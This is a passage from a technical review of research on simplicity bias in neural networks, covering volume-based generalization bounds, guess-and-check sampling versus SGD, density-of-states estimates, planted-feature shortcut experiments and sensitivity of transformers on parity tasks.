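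### Rank falls with depth

Huh and colleagues reported that deeper networks tend to have features of lower effective rank, both at random initialization and after training.

Linear networks show why depth could have this effect. Multiplying random matrices makes their singular values increasingly unequal, because a direction that one layer shrinks rarely recovers fully in later ones. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent normal entries, the ratio of the larger singular value to the smaller typically doubles with each matrix in a long product. After ten layers the ratio is about 1,000, and the effective rank is about 1.01 out of a possible 2.

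Teney and colleagues report that extra layers in tanh networks raise the frequency of the function, while Huh and colleagues' account predicts that they lower rank. A network can have low rank and compute a high-frequency function if it reduces its inputs to a few directions and its output varies rapidly along them, as in the seven-unit parity network.

### From volume to prediction error

A bias in the prior helps prediction only if functions that fit the data have a reasonable share of it. Valle Pérez and colleagues made this precise with a theorem by David McAllester. Let *P*(*U*) be the share of weight space that fits *m* training examples exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error ε of random weights from this region satisfies

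$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1}{m}\Big(1+2\ln m-\ln P(U)-\ln\delta\Big).$$

With 64 examples and 1 − δ = 95%, if one random network in a thousand fits the examples, the average error is at most about 30%. For a learner that treats all functions as equally likely, *P*(*U*) = 2^(−64) and the bound is 89%, which is worse than guessing. This argument is not circular, because *P*(*U*) does not depend on test error.

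The bound concerns random weights, so it applies to trained networks only if training picks roughly at random among the weights that fit the training data. In a first test, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-bit network on half of the 128 inputs. For simple targets, the network learned simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made fewer errors on the other half. This advantage disappeared for targets of nearly maximal complexity. The result shows that trained networks are biased in the same direction as random ones, but not that the two biases are equally strong.

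### Does SGD sample from the prior?

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two function by function. They trained a fully connected network to tell odd from even MNIST digits with 10,000 training images, and repeated this a million times from different initial weights. They defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions fit the training set. For each one they compared two probabilities. The first is the share of SGD runs that end at the function. The second is the probability of reaching it by drawing random weights until a network fits the training set *S*, which is

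$$P_B(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for every function that fits, where *P*(*S*) is the total prior probability of all such functions.

Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the second probability with a Gaussian process, which matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although an average function has a probability of only about 10^(−30). Under both methods, a few dozen functions made up 90% of the total probability. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two probabilities also correlated for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the prior is the main source of the bias and that the optimiser makes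 second-order corrections.

Part of this agreement would arise between any two accurate classifiers. When the error is under 2%, mistakes are rare and tend to fall on the same few difficult digits. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent. If so, two methods with similar error rates on those digits will also give similar probabilities to all the common functions.

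The Gaussian process is also an imperfect substitute for random sampling, partly because real networks have finite width. In addition, the main comparison conditions the process on outputs close to +1 or −1 for the training images, while a random network fits them if each output has the right sign. The stricter condition excludes networks that classify the training images correctly by only a small margin, and those networks turn out to matter.

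### Guess and check

One can avoid the approximation by drawing random weights for a finite network until it classifies every training example correctly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called "guess and check", in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*. They proposed what is now called the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the space, so an optimiser needs no special bias to find them.

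The method can take a very large number of guesses. If a network's outputs were coin tosses, fitting *n* examples with two classes would take 2^*n* guesses on average, or about four billion for 32 examples. Chiang and colleagues therefore used only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. They confirmed that this network can fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Guessed networks nevertheless did well on the test images, about as well as networks trained with SGD at the same training loss.

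Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only within narrow bands of training loss. They computed the loss after rescaling each layer to a fixed norm, because multiplying the weights of a ReLU network by a large number lowers its loss without changing its classifications. They note that SGD would do much better without the bands, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. If SGD reaches low-loss solutions that random draws seldom reach, comparing only networks of similar loss leaves out part of what training contributes.

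Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem, which was the scale of the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. The network's outputs are then so large that the loss becomes tiny as soon as every training example is classified correctly. The gradients almost vanish, and training stalls with some examples still close to the decision boundary. The scale does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer does not change the classifications.

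The experiment compared SGD with guess and check by training 2,000 networks with each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Starting from large weights, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. Starting from weights of the standard size, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve. When SGD was stopped after one pass through the data, its networks had about the same range of losses as those from guess and check, and they were still more accurate at equal loss.

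Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by random guessing that fitted all the training images. Further training improved test accuracy in almost every case, and the networks ended up about as accurate as those trained in the usual way. This is direct evidence against the volume hypothesis for training sets of 16 images, because most random networks that fit the images have mediocre test accuracy, and training moves away from these networks to better ones.

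Peleg and Hein describe the better solutions by their margin, which they estimate by dividing the network's output on an example by the steepest slope of its output on the training and test images. The margin is large when the network classifies its training examples clearly and small changes to an input have little effect. The effect of training in this experiment therefore fits definitions of simplicity based on low sensitivity and low frequency, rather than those based on short description or low rank.

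### Measuring volume with larger training sets

Physicists' methods for counting rare configurations make larger training sets possible. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one to a small network that separates points on spirals. Among the weight settings that fit the training points, the most common level of test accuracy was very high, and it increased with depth.

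*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks. The researchers treated the weights like particles in a simulated material and estimated the logarithm of the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance, which physicists call Boltzmann entropy. At low training loss, the test performance with the largest volume was generally at least as good as SGD's. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

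Pakman and colleagues suggested that the size of the training set explains the conflict between these results and those of Peleg and Hein. They examined training sets of intermediate size, using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so volume is the number of weight settings. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights and classified MNIST digits or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes.

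They use the Wang-Landau algorithm to estimate the density of states *g*(*A*, *Q*), which is the number of weight settings with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*. The algorithm starts with the same estimate for every pair of accuracies and then repeats four steps.

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Compute the new accuracies *A*′ and *Q*′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, *g*(*A*, *Q*)/*g*(*A*′, *Q*′)), and otherwise undo it.
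4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor greater than 1.

At first the walk spends most of its time at pairs of accuracies that many settings share. Step 4 raises the estimates for these pairs, and step 3 then makes the walk less likely to return to them. Eventually the walk visits all pairs about equally often. If one pair has a thousand times as many settings as another, this can happen only when the first pair's estimate is about a thousand times larger, so the estimates now show the relative numbers of settings. The algorithm then reduces the factor and repeats the process to refine the estimates.

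To save time, Pakman and colleagues covered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a range of about ten percentage points. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping parts of this region and sometimes exchanged weights. The largest run still took 645 hours. Each cell of the table gives the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images, followed by the average test accuracy after SGD.

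| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 55.9% | 66.6% / 78.3% | 75.0% / 81.7% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 46.2% | 70.5% / 77.0% | 72.9% / 80.0% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 58.0% | 68.7% / 83.6% | 77.1% / 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 56.3% | 62.1% / 69.4% | 67.3% / 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 49.9% | 61.5% / 67.6% | 65.6% / 72.4% |
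| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 76.9% | 68.1% / 79.8% |

SGD's average advantage falls from 23 percentage points with 30 examples to 10 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. Between 300 and 600 examples, the advantage grows slightly in three of the six cases, but by less than the variation between SGD runs.

Among networks that fit the training set, the test accuracy of a randomly chosen one also varies less as the training set grows. With 600 examples, the number of weight settings drops more steeply on either side of the most common accuracy than it does with 30.

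These results support the view that SGD matters less with more data, but the gap in percentage points overstates the change. All methods improve as the data grow, which leaves less room for a difference. On MNIST, the ratio of errors with random weights to errors with SGD rises from 1.6 with 30 examples to 1.8 with 600 for the wider network, but falls from 1.6 to 1.4 for the base network.

Two-valued weights also limit the comparison with ordinary training. They can't change in the small steps that gradient descent requires, so Pakman and colleagues used a variant that keeps a continuous copy of each weight and rounds it. Both the accuracy and the volumes may differ from those of a network with continuous weights trained by SGD.

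Yang and colleagues used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein, but the two earlier studies also differ in their tasks, network widths and methods of measuring volume, and any of these differences could have contributed to the disagreement. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that many good solutions can together have a large volume even if the region around each one is small.

### Width and depth

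If changing the architecture affects random and trained networks in the same way, the architecture is probably responsible, whereas if only trained networks improve, the cause is probably the optimiser. Three studies applied this reasoning to width and depth, and their results for random networks differed.

| Study | Task | Effect of width on random networks that fit | Effect of depth on them |
|---|---|---|---|
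| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of images, up to 32 examples | Almost none | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of images, 30 to 600 examples | Better | Mixed |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |

Peleg and Hein found that wider networks generalised better after training with SGD, but width made little difference to how well guessed networks generalised. Width also did not change the share of random networks that fitted the data. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Guessed networks generalised worse as depth increased, and trained networks either did the same or showed no change, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

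The third study proves its results for matrix factorisation, where width can hurt. Each entry in the product of two random matrices is a sum over the hidden units, so as the number of units grows, the entries of a suitably scaled product behave more and more like independent normal variables. Guessing weights until the known entries are right then gives no information about the missing ones. Gradient descent from small weights can still recover the missing entries because it builds up the matrix one direction at a time.

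Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is close to low rank. If the true matrix also has low rank, a guessed product that matches the known entries is more likely to match the missing ones too. In this setting, a deep enough network favours low rank even with random weights, while a wide, shallow one does so only when trained by gradient descent.

### Where the bias comes from, and which measure describes it

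Random networks built from common components already favour simple functions, so gradient descent is not the only source of the bias. Training on a few dozen images adds a substantial further bias, and training on a few hundred adds less in percentage points, but still some. Experiments that enlarge the initial weights give separate evidence that weakening the prior's bias changes what trained networks learn.

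The same comparisons provide much less evidence about which measure of simplicity is right. Density-of-states studies sort weights by test accuracy, and guess and check records only whether a network fits the training data and how well it predicts. Neither shows whether the networks that take up the most weight space are smooth, compressible or low in rank. The sampling studies do measure complexity, but low frequency, short formulas and repetitive outputs mostly occur together in the functions they sample.

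One result does separate volume from rank. *The Grokked Illusion* compares networks sampled from the regions of largest volume with networks trained using AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay. Both kinds solve modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face, for example) perfectly, but the high-volume networks had significantly higher effective rank in both their attention and fully connected layers. After memorising new, noisy data, they also kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75%. Weight decay tends to lower rank, so it may account for part of the difference in rank. Even so, large volume does not imply low rank on this task.

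## Experiments that plant several predictive features in the data

Experimenters can also decide in advance which solutions are available to a network, usually by building inputs that contain two or more features, such as a colour and a shape, that each predict the label. Any one of them is enough to fit the training data, so the training error doesn't show which one the network uses. To find out, experimenters randomise one feature at a time in the test inputs by replacing its value in each input with the value from another. The feature keeps its usual range of values but no longer carries information about the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the network relied on that feature alone, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network didn't use it.

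A network's preference for one feature over another is evidence for a definition of simplicity only if the features differ in simplicity under that definition and are otherwise alike. Features of real images differ in many ways at once, including how many pixels they cover, so most of these experiments use artificial data.

### Straight boundaries and slabs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a classifier needs to predict the label from it as well as possible. In a "linear" coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a "*k*-slab" coordinate, the two classes occupy *k* alternating bands between −1 and 1, and a classifier needs *k* − 1 pieces. A function of one variable with *k* − 1 pieces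 has *k* − 2 kinks, so this measure is close to the number of effective units.

The artificial inputs have 50 coordinates, which Shah and colleagues rotated at random so that no single coordinate contains a feature. They also made images by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The table gives results as AUC, which measures how well the network's outputs separate positive from negative examples. An AUC of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

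| Simplest feature | Other features | AUC, simplest feature randomised | AUC, all others randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear coordinate | 49 five-slab coordinates | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab coordinate | 49 seven-slab coordinates | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The networks could learn the complex features. With the simple coordinate removed, they reached 100% accuracy on the slabs from the same number of examples, and one of the image networks classified the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. The preference for the simple feature persisted even when there were 249 complex features. It also persisted with three optimisers, four types of unit, dropout, weight decay, and initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size.

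Shah and colleagues then made the linear coordinate uninformative in 10% of the examples, so it could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of the 49 seven-slab coordinates still predicted all of them. Even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings, the networks used only the linear coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy. Their training accuracy was 98% or more, so they had memorised many of the examples where the linear coordinate was uninformative instead of learning to use a slab coordinate.

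A theorem in the same paper covers a small case with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights of a network with one hidden layer are larger on the linear coordinate than on the slab coordinate by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates. A likely reason is that the first gradient steps respond mainly to differences between the class averages. The linear coordinate is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, so its averages differ. The slab coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, so it averages zero in both classes.

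The theorem is therefore equally consistent with a preference for low-order data statistics and a preference for few linear pieces. The comparison of five slabs with seven is more informative. Shah and colleagues chose the proportions in each band so that both classes have the same mean and variance. The classes first differ at the fourth order in both five-slab and seven-slab coordinates, so a preference for low-order statistics would not favour either. The two kinds of coordinate are also almost equal in scale, with variances of about 0.2. However, five slabs need fewer linear pieces and have a lower frequency, since the label changes four times across the same interval instead of six.

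### Cues that an untrained network already contains

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that one can partly predict which features a network will prefer before training it. They rendered shapes in different textures and colours, and trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the upper layers of networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images where two of these features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. The less preferred feature sometimes became harder to read than before training.

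Their second test used 32-bit inputs. Half the bits contained a feature that a linear classifier can compute, and the other half contained one that requires exclusive-or. The network preferred the linear feature even though it agreed with the label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the exclusive-or feature. An ideal coder would save about 0.25 bits per label by using the more reliable feature, or 65 bits over the 256 training examples. A modest difference in description length between the two features could outweigh that saving and justify the network's choice.

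*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared four equally predictive cues. In the training images, each class had its own colour, scale, shape and orientation, and the test images contained all the other combinations. A fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer all strongly preferred colour. ResNet20 also made some use of the other three cues, so all four can be ranked.

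Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by description length and volume. They estimated description length by the number of parameters in the smallest ResNet20 that could memorise the labels for a cue. To estimate volume, they started from a network that used one cue, moved its weights, retrained it on the ambiguous images, and recorded how far they could move the weights before the retrained network switched to another cue.

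| Cue | Rank by preference | Parameters needed | Rank by distance before switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | More than 273,000 | 4 |

The parameter counts match the preferences exactly, but they come from narrowing the network's layers, so they measure effective units at least as directly as description length. The distances put scale and shape in the opposite order from the preferences. They are also a poor measure of volume. In a space with 100,000 dimensions, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has more than 10^400 times the volume, so distances along a few random directions give little information about the total volume. Because the procedure retrains the network, it measures the starting points from which training reaches a cue, not the share of random networks that use it.

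### Features that win because they are large

Colour differs from orientation in more than complexity, since it changes the value of every pixel in an object. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied size separately. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Their inputs are sums of two features,

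$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where *z*_s and *z*_c are the values of the features, *w*_s and *w*_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and the α's set how large each feature is. Feature *s* is the potential shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but may fail when conditions change.

When features were equally predictive, networks preferred the larger one. If a feature was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. To measure this bias, Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, because some reliance on a correlated feature is statistically correct. Linear networks showed little bias. Adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced one, and more layers increased it.

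They also derived a condition for the bias in very wide two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime. Let μ be the distance of a feature's class averages from zero, in units of its standard deviation. The network is biased towards the larger feature if

$$\alpha_s\mu_s>\alpha_c\mu_c.$$

A feature that predicts 90% of the labels has μ = 1.28, and one that predicts 70% has μ = 0.52. The less reliable feature must therefore be about 2.4 times as large before the network is biased towards it. The derivation approximates the kernel by a polynomial and assumes little variation within each class. The two features' effects differ only in the ninth derivative under this approximation, so the result gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

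The same effect appears in images. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the circle when the circle was larger, even if the square was more predictive. On photographs of birds against land or water, networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour each helped the networks recognise birds in front of the wrong background.

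Several definitions of simplicity cannot explain why the larger feature wins. Both features in the sum above are linear, and a classifier based on either needs one piece, one direction in the input and a program of about the same length. Weight norm can explain the larger feature's advantage, because a larger feature needs smaller weights to produce the same output. Frequency can too, because it counts oscillations per unit of distance in the input space. A classifier that uses a feature ten times as large changes ten times as slowly along the relevant direction.

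### One direction out of many

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, propose a definition that doesn't require naming the features in advance. They call a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the input, even though the remaining directions are also enough to predict the label. To test this, they combine two inputs, taking the part along the chosen directions from the first and the rest from the second. The network should respond to the combination as it does to the first input. They report that networks with one hidden layer trained on photographs of common objects and of birds pass this test.

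They also prove an extreme case. Suppose that the coordinates are independent within each class, that a threshold on one coordinate (the linear coordinate) separates the classes, and that any number of other coordinates separate them only with curved boundaries. Under technical conditions, an infinitely wide ReLU network in the feature-learning regime ends up with two distinct units, both of which depend only on the linear coordinate.

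The theorem requires the linear coordinate to have an absolute value of at least 1 in every example, while the other coordinates take values that include −1, 0 and 1, so it covers only linear features with a large gap between the classes. The proof also relies on an earlier result that such networks converge to the largest margin for their weight norm, so low dimension and low norm lead to the same solution in this setting.

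A preference for low dimension, or few directions, could explain why the networks in the slab experiments used one coordinate instead of combining all 50. It cannot explain why they used a linear coordinate rather than a five-slab one, because each is a single direction. When Shah and colleagues made every coordinate a five-slab, networks with different initial weights relied on different coordinates. Each network still left useful coordinates unused, although all the coordinates were equally simple.

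Rank may still affect which features a network uses. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) studied how the singular values and vectors of weight matrices change during training, and used the findings to overcome reliance on misleading features in simple settings.

### Predicting when a network will switch features

The experiments so far show which feature a network relies on when the amount of data is fixed. Marty and colleagues used the two-part code, which adds the length of a model's description to the length of the corrections its predictions need, to predict how this changes as the data grow. The network should rely on an unreliable feature with a short description when the data set is small, but not when it is large.

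The images show handwritten digits, and the label states whether the digit is 5 or higher. In one version, the digit always predicts the label correctly, and its colour, red or green, agrees with the label 75% of the time. In another version, the digit predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, and the last column of pixels contains one of 100 random patterns. Red indicates the "5 or higher" label for half of the patterns, and green indicates it for the other half. Colour and pattern together determine the label exactly, but to use them a network has to memorise which half each pattern belongs to.

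The prediction and the observation come from separate sets of networks.

1. For each feature, Marty and colleagues shuffle everything else in the images, so that a network can learn only that feature.
2. They train new networks on larger and larger samples of these images and calculate the model cost from the prequential code length.
3. They measure how many bits per label the single-feature network needs on the original images.
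4. They add the two costs and find the number of examples at which the cheapest total passes from one feature to the other.
5. They train other networks on the original images, shuffle one feature at a time in the test set, and find the number of examples at which the more damaging shuffle changes.

Across all the versions tested, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976 and lay close to the line where the two are equal. As predicted, more noise in the colour made the networks switch to digits earlier, and more patterns made them switch to patterns later. The predicted switches are abrupt, but the networks switched gradually and used both features near the switch point. All the networks were small and fully connected because measuring code length takes so many training runs.

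An example with invented learning curves illustrates the calculation. Suppose the colour agrees with the label 75% of the time, so a network that knows this needs 0.81 bits per label. Suppose also that a network takes 20 examples, at 1 bit each, to learn the rule. A network trained on digits alone learns more slowly, as the table shows.

| Labels sent | Bits per label, digit network | Running total, digit | Running total, colour |
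|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 85 |
| 101–400 | 0.80 | 340 | 328 |
| 401–1,600 | 0.40 | 820 | 1,302 |
| 1,601–6,400 | 0.10 | 1,300 | 5,196 |

If the digit network settles at 0.05 bits per label, the 6,400 labels in the table would have taken 320 bits at that rate, and the other 980 bits are the description length of the model. The colour model's description length is about 4 bits. With *N* examples, the totals are 980 + 0.05*N* bits for the digit and 4 + 0.81*N* bits for the colour, so the digit's total becomes the shorter one at about 1,280 examples.

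Marty and colleagues also allow partly trained models, which are less accurate but take fewer bits to describe. The digit network trained on 400 examples takes 340 − 160 = 180 bits to describe and needs another 0.40 bits per label. Its total of 180 + 0.40*N* bits falls below the colour's at about 430 examples, so the predicted switch comes there instead of at 1,280. The switch would come at about 140 examples if the colour agreed with the label 65% of the time, and at about 1,760 if it agreed 90% of the time.

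### How much of the prediction is built in

Partly trained models also make it clear what the theory is comparing. Let ℓ(*m*) be the number of bits per label that a single-feature network needs after training on *m* examples, and assume it is the same on the shuffled and the original images. If one uses the network trained on *n* examples to encode *N* labels, the total cost is

$$J(n)=\int_0^n\big[\ell(m)-\ell(n)\big]\,dm+N\,\ell(n),\qquad \frac{dJ}{dn}=(N-n)\,\ell'(n).$$

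The loss ℓ falls as the number of examples rises, so *J* decreases until *n* = *N* and increases afterwards. The cheapest model is the one trained on exactly *N* examples, and its total cost is

$$J(N)=\int_0^N\ell(m)\,dm.$$

This is the running total in the table. The theory therefore predicts a switch when the digit network's accumulated loss falls below the colour network's. The only information it uses about the features is how fast this type of network learns each of them. If the digit network in the example needed twice as many examples to reach each level, the predicted switch would move from 430 to about 870, even if the shortest program for recognising digits stayed the same. Marty and colleagues state that a simple model, in their sense, is one that a network learns from few examples.

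The agreement is still informative, because networks trained on both features could have behaved differently from networks trained on one, for example by always relying on colour once they had learned it. The experiment shows that, for these images, the separate learning curves predict which feature the network uses. It does not show that the network uses digits or colours because of their description length in any language other than the one the network itself defines. A stricter test would estimate the code lengths with one kind of learner and use them to predict which feature another kind uses.

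The number of patterns provides some evidence that isn't built in. Any learner or program must store more arbitrary facts to sort 200 random patterns into two groups than to sort two patterns, so description length rises in every ordinary language. But separating more random patterns also takes a more complicated boundary, so a preference for few linear pieces would explain the later switch equally well.

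The noisy slab experiment can test whether networks minimise description length under an ordinary code. The linear coordinate leaves 10% of the labels undetermined, so encoding the labels takes an average of 0.1 bits each, or 4,000 bits for the 40,000 training examples. A seven-slab rule leaves none undetermined. Both rules must specify a direction in the input, and the slab rule also needs six thresholds, which take about 60 bits at a generous 10 bits each. A learner that minimised total description length under this code would switch to the slab rule after about 600 examples, but the networks had not switched after 40,000.

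This result counts against the idea that networks minimise description length in an ordinary description language. It could still be consistent with minimising prequential code length, because a network that stays near chance on slabs for more than 4,000 examples would assign them a model complexity above 4,000 bits. But then the explanation is that the network fails to use slabs because it learns them slowly.

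A similar trade-off appears in work on in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Transformers trained on a collection of tasks sometimes treat a new prompt as one of the tasks they have seen, and sometimes use a more general solution. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models the change between the two as Bayesian updating, in which each solution gains weight for low loss and loses weight for complexity. Under this framework, the transformer's behaviour is a weighted mixture of the two solutions, which resembles the gradual change that Marty and colleagues observed more closely than their own prediction of an abrupt change does. However, the framework assumes a simplicity bias, so its success is evidence for the trade-off rather than for a particular measure of complexity.

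### Simple, or merely learned first

A feature that a network learns early can prevent it from learning others. With the usual classification loss, an example's influence on the weight updates is proportional to the probability that the network still assigns to the wrong label. Once a simple feature lets the network assign 99% to the right label, the example has about 1% of its full influence, and other features receive little further training. Hermann and colleagues review one team's proposal that this is a reason networks miss predictive features. On this account, the network relies on whichever feature it learns fastest, whatever the reason for that speed.

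Shah and colleagues tested the account by making a network learn the complex feature first. They took a network that classified perfectly with seven-slab coordinates, replaced a coordinate it did not use with a linear one, and continued training. The network began to use the linear coordinate as well. When they started instead from a mixture of this network's weights and random weights that was at least half random, the final network used only the linear coordinate. Learning the complex feature first therefore helps the network keep using it, but does not remove the bias toward the linear one.

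Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, ran a related test on networks trained to output two features separately. The easy feature was one bit of the input, and the hard one was the parity of four other bits. Both outputs reached perfect test accuracy, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, and the gap closed when the analysis also counted every pattern of the four bits from which a network could compute their parity. Learning order and the number of ways to compute a feature together explained the difference. However, the experiment measures how strongly a network represents features it is trained to output, which may not determine which feature it would use if either were enough.

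Lampinen and colleagues note that parity is harder by several overlapping measures, including the network size and the number of updates and examples needed to learn it. The same overlap limits what most planted-feature experiments can show.

### Which definitions the preferences separate

The table compares what a classifier needs in order to use each feature in four pairs where the preference is clear. Each entry describes the preferred feature relative to the other.

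| Preferred feature | Other feature | Frequency | Linear pieces | Directions in the input | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Five-slab | Lower | Fewer | Same | Slightly shorter |
| Five-slab | Seven-slab | Lower | Fewer | Same | Almost the same |
| Linear, 95% reliable | Seven-slab, fully reliable | Lower | Fewer | Same | Slightly shorter |
| Large linear | Small linear | Lower | Same | Same | Same |

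Frequency is the only measure in the table that favours the winner in every row. The number of pieces does not explain the preference for large features, and the number of directions explains none of the four results. Program length favours the winner so slightly that the slab's better predictions should have outweighed it many times over in the third row.

Weight norm predicts the preferred feature as well as frequency does, because in each pair the preferred feature takes smaller weights to use. The pairs therefore cannot separate these two definitions. They also include no case in which frequency and the number of pieces favour opposite features. Such a case could pair a feature along which the label changes once, within a very narrow gap, with one along which it changes several times, across wide gaps.

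## Experiments on targets where the measures disagree

Researchers can also choose a target that is simple by one measure and complex by another. Parity is the usual choice, because it has a one-line rule but the highest possible sensitivity. Sparse parity, which is the parity of a few bits of a longer string, has a similarly short rule but much lower sensitivity.

### Parity of every bit and parity of a few

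In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs on strings of 40 bits. A transformer processes all positions at once through attention, while an LSTM reads one bit at a time and updates an internal memory. Both trained on 30,000 random strings. One target was the parity of all 40 bits, and the other was the parity of four bits whose positions the network had to discover.

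| Target | Average sensitivity | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 40 | Struggled to fit or generalise | Generalised well |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | 4 | Generalised well | 100% on training strings, near 50% on new ones |

A program for the four-bit parity is slightly longer than one for the full parity, because naming four positions out of 40 takes about 16.5 bits. Description length in an ordinary language therefore predicts similar results for the two targets, with a small advantage for the full parity. The transformers' results instead match the ranking by sensitivity, and the LSTMs' results match the reverse ranking, so no single ranking of the two targets fits both architectures.

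Transformers also reached perfect accuracy on new strings when 5% to 20% of the training labels for the four-bit parity were wrong, although some began to memorise the errors after long training. The two architectures did not always differ, however. With 20-bit strings, both learned both targets, and with only 1,000 training examples the transformers overfitted the four-bit parity too.

Bhattamishra and colleagues say that a bias towards low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse parity. A calculation supports this. A function that gives the right answer on the 30,000 training strings and 0 on every other string has an average sensitivity of about one in a million, because the training strings are a tiny share of the 2^40 possible ones. A learner that chose the exact fit with the lowest average sensitivity would prefer this function to the parity and would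 fail on new strings.

Forty bits have 102,091 products of four bits or fewer, more than three for each training example. Many combinations of these products therefore fit the data, so low degree does not single out the sparse parity either. The parity uses only one product, which gives it a short description. Success on sparse parity is therefore evidence for a bias toward short descriptions or toward functions that depend on few inputs. The transformers' failure on full parity counts against the first explanation when description length is measured in ordinary languages.

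Because a network with no bias would also fail on full parity, two experiments measured the sensitivity of the learned functions. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained both architectures on 1,000 strings with random labels until they fitted every label. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but ended lower in the transformers. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs of random ten-bit functions, then had them label all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially when the training set was small.

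In 2024 Vasudeva and colleagues proposed low sensitivity as a common measure of simplicity across tasks. Using it this way requires a definition of sensitivity that covers inputs other than bits. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* mentions such an extension and its connection with grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. The evidence from inputs other than bit strings is mixed. On two data sets of sentiment-labelled text, Bhattamishra and colleagues saw sensitivity rise during training, but they did not find that transformers consistently ended with low-sensitivity functions.

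### Why sensitive functions sit in sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin trace the transformers' difficulty with parity to attention, which computes a weighted average over positions. In a string of *n* bits, flipping one bit usually changes this average by only about 1/*n*. To compute parity, a transformer has to amplify that small change until it reverses the output.

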